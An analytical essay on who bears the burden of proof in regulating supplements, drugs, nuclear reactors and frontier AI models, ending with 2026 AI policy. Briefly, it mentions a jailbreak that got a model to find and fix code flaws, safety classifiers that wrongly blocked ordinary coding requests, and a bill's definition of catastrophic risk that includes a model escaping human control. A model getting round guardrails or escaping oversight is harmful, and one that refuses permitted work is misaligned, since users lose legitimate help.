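The most obvious advantage of a post-market regime is that companies can enter the market cheaply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements*, the number of supplements on sale in the United States grew from 4,000 in 1994 to about 55,000. Traver (2023) reports that sales grew from $4 billion to $72 billion. These figures do not show that the products work, and many probably do nothing. But a company cannot usually patent a vitamin or a common herb, so it could never earn back the cost of large trials. If trials were required, useful supplements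 would disappear along with the useless ones. FDA (2003) describes the 1994 Act as an attempt to balance consumers' access to supplements against the agency's power to act.

Post-market regimes can also produce evidence that no trial could. Among millions of customers, injuries too rare to show up in a trial will appear, and people will use the product in ways that researchers would avoid, such as with a lot of coffee before running in hot weather. One of the studies behind the ephedra ban found that ephedra accounted for 64% of reported bad reactions to herbs in the United States but only 0.82% of herbal sales. Comparing ephedra with other herbs helps account for strokes that would have happened anyway, but only partly, since people are more likely to report a reaction to a product they have read about in the news.

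Others can also do some of the regulator's work. Retailers, insurers, sports leagues, state governments and injured customers' lawyers all pressured ephedra sellers before the federal ban. Asbestos use collapsed under similar pressure while the EPA was losing in court.

Requiring proof of safety in advance is often a waste of money if the worst that can happen is mild. A rough calculation shows when. The harm a bad product does before somebody stops it is approximately

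*N* × *r* × *h* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of users a year, *r* the share of them who are hurt, *h* the cost of each injury and *T* the number of years until the product is off the market. Suppose a hand cream with 200,000 users gives one in 1,000 of them a rash that costs them $100 in discomfort and treatment, and that it takes two years to get the cream off the market. The total harm is

200,000 × 0.001 × $100 × 2 = $40,000.

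By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 volunteers to rule out a rash this rare before selling the cream. Such a trial would cost far more than $40,000, and most creams would pass it.

Now suppose that the product gives one user in 100,000 a stroke, and that each stroke does $5 million of harm. The harm over two years is $20 million, although the injury is a hundred times rarer. If removing the product takes eleven years, as it did with ephedra, the harm is $110 million.

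### When waiting for proof works

A post-market regime works best when *T* is small, which requires people to quickly notice the harm, connect it to the product, prove it and get the product off sale.

The hand cream does well on all of these. The rash appears within a day where the customer applied the cream, and the customer stops using it and complains. Strokes among ephedra users also appeared quickly, but they looked like any other stroke, so the FDA needed to know how often strokes happened to people who did not take ephedra. Workers exposed to asbestos often fell ill decades later, perhaps after their employer had closed. A regulator that waits for such illnesses to appear is too late to prevent the exposures that caused them.

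The regulator also needs someone to collect the evidence and hand it over. If companies may keep complaints to themselves, a post-market regime relies on customers writing to the government, and few do. Requiring sellers to report injuries costs them little compared with a clinical trial. So does letting the regulator order tests without first showing danger, a power the EPA lacked until 2016.

What the regulator has to prove also matters. The FDA succeeded against ephedra because it only had to show that the risks outweighed the benefits, and the benefits were small. The EPA had far stronger evidence that asbestos kills, but lost because it also had to show that no milder measure would be enough. Both agencies had the burden of proof, and their results differed mostly because they had to meet different standards.

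If a product stays on sale until the last appeal, its maker gains from prolonging the dispute, even with a weak case. Faster procedures help. A rule suspending sales once a confirmatory trial had failed would also help, though the FDA would then sometimes mistakenly take a useful drug away from patients for a while.

The harm should also stop when sales stop. With a pill it does, except for people already hurt. But asbestos is still in millions of buildings and endangers anyone who drills into it, so a ban on new products prevents only part of the harm.

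Waiting for proof of harm does not work when the first clear proof would be a disaster. A nuclear regulator cannot wait for core meltdowns to learn whether reactors are safe enough, so it has to rely on warning signs, such as a cracked tube or a rust stain on a reactor vessel lid, that rarely prove anything by themselves. In November 2001, the surest way to find out whether the Davis-Besse reactor was safe was to shut it down and inspect it, but the NRC's staff thought they had to know it was unsafe before they could order a shutdown.

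## What licensing does to testing, safety and cost

Unlike FirstEnergy, which was already running Davis-Besse, a company applying for a licence has to pay for tests before it can start. Carpenter and Ezell argue that these tests cost more than the agency's final decision. Much of the benefit also comes from the tests. Their price also deters some companies from applying, an effect that is harder to see.

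### Who applies

A company that knows its drug is useless might still apply for approval, because a trial can succeed by luck. Let α (alpha) be the chance that a useless drug passes, *C* the cost of the trial and *R* the profit that approval would bring. On average the company gains α × *R* from applying and pays *C*, so it applies only if

α × *R* > *C*.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives a rule for regulators from this. If the regulator sets α just below *C*/*R*, companies that know their product is useless have no reason to apply, and the regulator doesn't need to know which companies those are. In this model the test serves mainly to deter bad applicants, and less to find out the truth about each product.

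Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work through an example. A trial costs $10 million, a useless drug passes 5% of the time, and a drug that works passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect

0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million,

so it stays away. A company with a working drug can expect to make $70 million and applies. Every drug that gets approved therefore works.

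If approval is worth $1 billion, the useless drug has an expected profit of $40 million. The regulator runs the same test as before, but companies now submit useless drugs too. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every good one. On average, one of the 20 passes, while the good drug has an 80% chance of passing, so about 56% of approved drugs are useless.

The regulator could cut the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5%. The company would then lose $5 million on average by testing the useless drug, even with a billion-dollar prize. But in a trial of the same size, the working drug's chance of passing would fall from 80% to about 46%, and the company would need nearly twice as many patients to restore it to 80%.

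For the same reason, companies leave some good drugs untested. If a trial costs $50 million, a drug with an 80% chance of passing is worth testing only if approval would bring in more than $62.5 million, which it may not do if only a few thousand people have the disease. For drugs that treat rare diseases, the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives companies tax credits, which lower *C* in the model, and a period of exclusive sales, which raises *R*.

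### Companies that don't know

Companies seldom know whether a drug works before a large trial. If a company in the first example thinks that there is a chance *q* that its drug works, it applies when

(0.8 × *q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*)) × $100 million > $10 million,

which is true for any *q* above about 7%. The cost of the trial keeps out frauds and very long shots, but a company with an honest one-in-ten hope goes ahead, and the trial has to sort out the rest.

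Late-stage trials screen out many drugs. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new medicines that entered these trials between 1998 and 2008, and 54% of them failed. In more than half of those failures the drug did not work well enough, and in another 17% it was not safe enough. Presumably most of the companies had believed in their drugs when they paid for the trials.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that 13.8% of drug development programmes that began human testing ended in approval, and only 3.4% of those for cancer. They used records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a similar overall figure of 11.8%. The FDA formally rejects very few of the drugs that fail. Companies abandon the others, sometimes because the market looks too small and often because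 they can see that the results would not persuade the agency.

Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does but is still unsure of its quality. They find that the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. They also predict that when development is short, companies with cheap testing, usually the large ones, will account for more of the bad approvals, and that long development will reverse the pattern. Their study of 25 years of FDA approvals supports this, though other differences between large and small companies could explain part of the result.

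*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that also chooses the size of its trial. A company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment does best with the smallest trial the regulator allows, because a small trial is cheap and its result depends more on luck. A minimum trial size therefore matters almost as much as the statistical threshold.

### When the prize is too big

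In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) calculated how strict a test must be to deter companies from running trials of useless drugs. Dividing an average phase 3 cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million gives 14.9%, so a test that a useless drug passes less often than that would deter a company expecting an average profit. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, which earns about 5.5 times as much, the figure is 2.7%. The FDA's usual threshold for a single trial, 2.5%, is just strict enough even in that case, and the old two-trial custom is far stricter than either case requires.

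Bates and colleagues are less reassured. They assume that late-stage testing costs only $50 million, since a bluffing company would pick cheap trials, and some drugs earn far more than Tetenov's top tenth. Dividing that $50 million by the chance of a lucky pass gives the profit above which a useless drug becomes a good bet:

| Evidence the regulator accepts | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit that makes the gamble worthwhile |
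|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with an unusually strong result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One trial at the usual threshold | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| Two trials, at least one successful | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The table uses a cost of $50 million in every row, although one trial should cost less than two. If one trial costs half as much, the profit in the third row falls to $1 billion.

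Few drugs will earn $80 billion in profit, but quite a few earn $2 billion, so the FDA's shift towards accepting one trial weakens the deterrent as well as the evidence. The FDA still requires further support beyond that trial, which restores some of the deterrent. The last row is plausible, because the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021 after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

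Critics of a similar calculation objected in The Cancer Letter that it leaves out the cost of drugs that failed earlier. Suppose a company starts with 400 useless drugs. Even if phase 2 costs only $5 million per drug, the 360 that fail there cost $1.8 billion. Phase 3 trials of the other 40 cost $880 million, and one drug passes by luck. The company needs to earn well over $2.5 billion from that drug to break even. The objection is sound for a company that sends useless drugs through the whole process, but weaker for one that has begun to doubt a drug that is ready for phase 3, because it has already spent the phase 2 money.

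The model also represents each application as a one-off gamble. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company hoping to win approval for its next ten drugs has a reason not to bluff with this one. The inequality is probably a better guide when a company has little reputation to lose.

### Knowledge nobody else would pay for

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that licensing is useful more for making companies study their products than for keeping bad ones off the market. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. Without that incentive, a company that paid for a trial and found its popular drug useless would mostly be helping patients and its rivals.

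Medicine offers a rough test of this argument, because doctors can prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA hasn't reviewed. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of American office prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were for uses without FDA approval, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support. Some of the difference in evidence between approved and unapproved uses must arise because companies seek approval for the uses they expect to succeed. But once doctors can prescribe a drug for a second condition, its maker often has no reason to test whether it works for that condition.

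Licensing also lets someone other than the seller see the test results. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of them. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that suggested the drug had worked. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% by the FDA's count.

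The FDA had the whole record only because companies had to file their trials with it, but at the time it did little to tell doctors about the unpublished ones. The public got much of this knowledge only after Congress passed a second law, which required companies to post the results of many trials in a public registry from 2007.

According to AI Now, a regulator's power is greatest just before a product goes on sale, when the company most wants its approval, and drops sharply afterwards. The institute also sees flaws in the FDA model. It says that regulatory hurdles hinder competition between drug companies, and that an agency funded by industry fees may come to depend on the industry.

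### Fewer drugs after 1962

American companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 amendments for nearly all of the fall. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he used the pre-1962 relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and got a figure close to the old rate.

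He then compared what patients lost and gained. He reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs would have dropped off faster before the law than after it. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law had saved patients very little money on useless drugs. According to Healthcare Economist, he estimated the net cost as equal to about a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

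His prediction is the weaker part of the argument. The number of new drugs had peaked around 1959 and was falling before Congress acted, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to allow for this by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs much more loosely in the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which explains only about half of the decline.

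Peltzman's measure of benefit also relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. The review of pre-1962 drugs gives good reason to doubt that they do, since doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for years. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless pill will often see them get better.

The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of their value. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner told Congress that the number of major new drugs had stayed roughly stable for two decades, and that most of the drop was in minor ones. His agency had an interest in saying so, but Peltzman did count a cure and another version of an existing sedative equally.

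Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2022), the best recent study in this line, examines two cases of looser regulation instead of making the long comparison with the 1950s. After Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs in 2017 and approvals became easier, more companies entered the market and prices fell. He estimates that the FDA's quick action on Covid vaccines in 2020 brought far larger gains than any earlier change in drug regulation. He adds that patients waiting for a drug use untested substitutes, and most calculations leave this out. The economics blog Marginal Revolution has long used the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die waiting for a drug that is approved too late.

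The Covid-19 vaccines are strong evidence that drugs can be developed faster, but weak evidence that regulators should require less proof. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine enrolled about 43,000 people, many times more than most drugs are tested on. The company saved time by overlapping the trial phases and making doses before it had the results, and governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering in advance.

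The FDA's review is now a small part of the wait for a new drug. According to an industry chart that Tetenov reproduces, discovery and laboratory work take three to six years, human trials six or seven, and the review six months to two years. Cutting the trials would save much more time than eliminating the review, but some trials produce evidence that patients are paying for. The American lag behind other countries has also mostly disappeared. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that, among new drugs approved in both the United States and either Europe or Canada between 2001 and 2010, about 64% reached American patients first.

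Critics often cite beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans. One estimate put the deaths from the delay at more than 10,000 a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but say that it was not based on a rigorous statistical method, and that they knew of no replication that confirmed or refuted it.

### Is the test too strict?

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall. They used national data on how much illness and death each disease causes to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a useful one, much as the formula with *B* and *H* did for the varnish. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. For prostate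 cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than usual. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a revised version with the same general result.

Their calculation takes the mix of drugs entering trials as given, but Bates and colleagues object that a looser threshold would change that mix. If testing costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of passing, a company can expect to profit from testing it once approval would bring in more than about $180 million, which many cancer drugs earn. The 27.9% threshold might still be right if companies kept submitting the same drugs, but they would have less reason to do so.

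A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) argues that the calculation is too favorable to the FDA because it ignores what happens after the decision. Testing continues after a bad drug goes on sale, so the mistake can be corrected, whereas a rejected drug produces no more evidence. The commentary also argues that a strict regulator discourages research into the next drug. The point about correction is true, but it omits that correction can take a long time, as it did with Makena.

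None of these studies finds that a single threshold suits every disease. The FDA already varies its standard informally by accepting weaker evidence for deadly diseases with no treatment. Hossain and colleagues applied their model to three major drug categories and found that a 5% threshold fitted the median revenue in each. They also warn that a stricter test would drive out useful low-revenue drugs before useless high-revenue ones.

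### What turns up after approval

Licensing does not keep every dangerous drug off the market, because the trials before approval are too small to reveal every risk. The FDA approved 222 new medicines from 2001 to 2010. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed them until early 2017 and found that 71, or 32%, had a postmarket safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label) and 59 public safety alerts. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

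A third of the 222 drugs had safety problems, but only three did enough harm to come off the market. For the others, the agency or the company learned who should avoid the drug or what to watch for. Which drugs had problems is a better guide to the quality of the decisions than how many did. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and among those that the FDA approved close to its review deadline. That is what one would expect if thinner evidence and hurried reviewers let more problems through, though drugs for more serious diseases are also riskier. The study counts only problems that somebody noticed, so it may miss a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness.

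A single withdrawn drug can do more harm than all the others combined. Merck stopped selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in September 2004 after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting cite an estimate, based on an FDA epidemiologist's work, that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths.

Those deaths matter for the best-known estimate of the net effect of faster review. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the fee law of 1992, by speeding up approvals, had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn from the market had taken at most 56,000. If the lower estimate of deaths from Vioxx is right and each victim lost only five years, that drug alone accounts for 135,000 lost years. It would be unfair to blame the fee law for all of them, since a slower review of the same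 file might not have found the danger. But the upper limit of 56,000 looks far too low, which puts the wide margin between benefit and harm in doubt.

### What a reactor licence costs

NuScale, an Oregon company that designed a small water-cooled reactor, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for design certification. It applied at the end of 2016, the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, and the certification became final in January 2023.

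Most of that money did not go to the NRC. In 2015 the GAO (by then the Government Accountability Office) estimated that developing and certifying a new reactor design costs $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees. As with drugs, most of the cost is in producing the evidence. Nobody can say how much of the $500 million NuScale would have spent without licensing, because a careful builder would want to know how a pump behaves when the power fails even if no regulator asked. The company would have needed less documentation and perhaps fewer tests.

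A licence for one design can also be worth less than it cost. The certificate covered a 50-megawatt reactor module, but NuScale had meanwhile decided it needed 77 megawatts to compete. The NRC had to review the larger version separately and approved it in May 2025. The first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, had cancelled its plant in November 2023 after the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. NuScale and its partners mostly blamed the price of materials and higher interest rates.

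The timing of a review matters at least as much as its length. A company that has borrowed $8 billion at 7% pays $560 million in interest for each year that a finished plant stands idle, but a year of review before construction costs it mainly salaries and fees. Licensing clearly raised the cost of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Its owners finished the reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until March 1990, mostly because Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning. The main owner went bankrupt in 1988.

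### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors begun in the mid-1970s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. The rules became much stricter over the same years, and after Three Mile Island the NRC required changes to plants that were half built, so workers tore out pipes and cables and installed them again. Regulation probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though.

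*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and much more gently in France, and fell in South Korea. All of these countries license reactors, so licensing doesn't have to make them unaffordable. South Korea repeatedly built the same few designs with the same companies, whereas American utilities ordered dozens of different plants from different contractors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures and that leaving interest out of the study hides the cost of delay. These are serious objections to the exact numbers, but the contrast between the United States and France doesn't depend on the Korean data.

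*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) separates the causes by breaking down plant costs, using five decades of American data. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft costs", such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects got much less done per hour than the industry had expected, by a factor of 13 in the worst case. Later plants of the same design also cost more than the first one, although practice should make them cheaper.

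Regulation may still cause some of the soft costs. If a rule requires an inspector to witness and document a weld, the welder has to wait, and the delay appears in the bill as supervision or low productivity. So this study's split between regulation and management is imprecise and probably understates the effect of regulation.

Both licensing and construction problems delayed the Vogtle nuclear plant. Its owners had their licence before most of the construction, but the two reactors took about seven years longer than planned, and the total cost rose from around $14 billion to more than $35 billion. The builders started before they had finished the detailed drawings, factories delivered faulty modules, and Westinghouse, which designed the plant, went bankrupt in 2017. Licensing also held up the work in 2012, when the steel reinforcement for the foundation didn't match the certified design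 and the builders waited months for the NRC to amend the licence. Finishing the drawings first would have reduced the number of amendments needed, and the modules would have been faulty even if the plant hadn't needed a licence.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of energy than natural gas or coal. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear, 2.8 for natural gas and 24.6 for coal. (A terawatt-hour would supply about 100,000 American homes for a year.) The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the figures for gas and coal include deaths from air pollution.

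Counts of Chernobyl's victims vary a great deal. Our World in Data uses 433, while some projections of later cancers reach 9,000. Nuclear plants had produced about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, and about 2,300 people died because of Fukushima, nearly all from the stress of the evacuation. With the higher figure for Chernobyl, the rate becomes

(9,000 + 2,300) / 97,000 ≈ 0.12,

which is still less than a twentieth of the rate for gas.

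Licensing seems to explain some of nuclear power's safety, but not all of it. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Reactors of the Chernobyl type had no full containment building, and it is hard to see how the NRC would have licensed one. But part of nuclear power's advantage over coal has nothing to do with regulation, because nuclear fuel gives off no smoke, and even a badly regulated nuclear plant does less damage on an ordinary day than a coal plant.

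If licensing made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, it also caused deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million such deaths between 1971 and 2009, by replacing mostly coal. Each plant that a utility cancelled because of the cost of regulation therefore counts against licensing. But utilities cancelled many American plants for other reasons, such as high interest rates and slower growth in demand after 1973, so nobody knows how many cancellations regulation caused.

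### No world without the regulator

The effects of drug licensing are hard to measure because no country has two identical drug markets, one with licensing and one without. Before-and-after studies mix the effects of the 1962 law with those of everything else that changed in medicine. Comparisons between countries have become less useful, because nearly every rich country now licenses drugs and a company usually runs one set of trials for all of them. A country that dropped its own rules would still benefit from the tests the FDA requires.

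Licensing also works alongside the courts, where patients can sue drug makers over unsafe products and inadequate warnings. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* finds that when the agency already enforces a demanding level of safety, the threat of lawsuits adds cost without making drugs any safer. If so, lawsuits would probably do more for safety if licensing were abolished, but a study of today's courts can't show how much of the lost enforcement they would replace.

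The products that licensing deters are hard to study because, as Tetenov notes, nobody can observe the proposals that a testing rule keeps away. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that a regulator that doesn't know what companies believe about their products can estimate its share of false approvals only if the decision to apply reveals something about those beliefs. An agency that approves nearly every application may be too lenient, or its rules may have deterred companies with bad products.

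Reactors allow a slightly better comparison, because the US government has run some of its own without a commercial licence. The Navy has operated reactors at sea for thousands of reactor-years without a meltdown. A small experimental Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. Hyman Rickover, the demanding director of the Navy's programme, controlled its reactor design and crew training for about three decades. He asked for much of the evidence that a licensing agency would have, so the Navy's record can't show how safe reactors would be without that scrutiny.

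## Who bears the burden for AI releases in current law and bills

As of December 2026, no U.S. law requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Yet in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two most capable models for every customer within hours. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since drafted bills that would give the government a clearer power to stop a model, and these differ mainly in who would have to prove what.

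Most of these laws and bills work in one of three ways. A few require a license before release, as the laws for drugs and reactors do. Others set up an injunction regime, in which the government must justify stopping a model after its release, either to a judge or at a hearing. Disclosure laws only require developers to publish or report certain facts.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, tests how good a model is at hacking and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

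The developer can decline, and the order contains no power to stop a release if the tests go badly. Nobody bears a burden of proof, and release is the default. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some in the industry wanted 14 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness.

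The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the NSA's threshold is classified. The firm also thinks a voluntary scheme may become normal practice if most of the industry joins.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control, which the administration used ten days later.

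### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is a version with extra guardrails, which Anthropic had released to the public. On 12 June the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. That included its own foreign employees, since American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

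The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's guardrails, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon.

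Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable 5 on 30 June. In return, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic added classifiers (programs that spot and block dangerous requests) and agreed to give the government access to models before release. The new classifiers blocked too much, so some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model for a few weeks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

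For those eighteen days, Anthropic was in roughly the position of a drug company waiting for approval, except that it had no published standard to meet. It would also have had trouble challenging the controls in court, because the main export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on hearings and judicial review.

Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release anything, since nobody can yet build guardrails that resist every attack. This is a strong objection to the standard the government seems to have applied, but most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have had reasons they could not put in a letter. Anthropic did want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair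 and transparent process.

The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. No licensing law backed the request, but such a request is hard to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

### Promises and published plans

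On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

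State laws are enforceable but require less than a licence would. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic, which supported the bill, describes it as relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the law lets the developer decide how much safety to promise.

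SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was stricter than SB 53, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are closer to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

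### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not need approval before release.

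The Act splits the burden of proof. A developer must be able to show that it meets these duties, by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a developer to reduce a risk that the Commission found in its own evaluation of the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

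China comes closest to drug-style approval. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. The company tests the service and submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can also run its own tests. In practice, a public chatbot cannot launch until the regulator has registered it, which requires an adequate file.

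China also sets a pass mark, which the American proposals lack. A technical standard for these assessments calls for companies to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. Political content is high on the list of what makes an answer unacceptable. Several hundred services have registered, so a licensing system for chatbots is possible. But by the rule of three, even a model with a perfect score on 1,000 questions could still give a bad answer 3 times in 1,000. The measures also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

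### Bills that make the government prove its case

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

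Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the risk is imminent. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how this would work:

1. On a preliminary finding, the secretary issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
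2. A final order needs the full written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has the burden of justifying the order.
4. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and from there to the appeals court.

The model can be off the market before the hearing, so its developer has no reason to drag out the case the way the maker of Makena did. But if an order expires and the secretary does nothing, the model can go back on sale, whereas an unapproved drug stays off the market.

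Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make the Fable directive harder to repeat, though the government might argue that an export control rests on other grounds.

The bill's licensing regime applies to auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor, called an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, the auditor would have to show that it is independent of the industry and has an adequate plan for checking models. If models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, it would lose the licence unless it could show that it had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The auditor would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk,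 much like the test Hinton proposed in November.

An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need such an auditor, and notes that the bill gives the government no power to demand documents. For smaller developers, the secretary could therefore have to prove a danger with evidence held mostly in the developer's files, as the FDA had to with ephedra.

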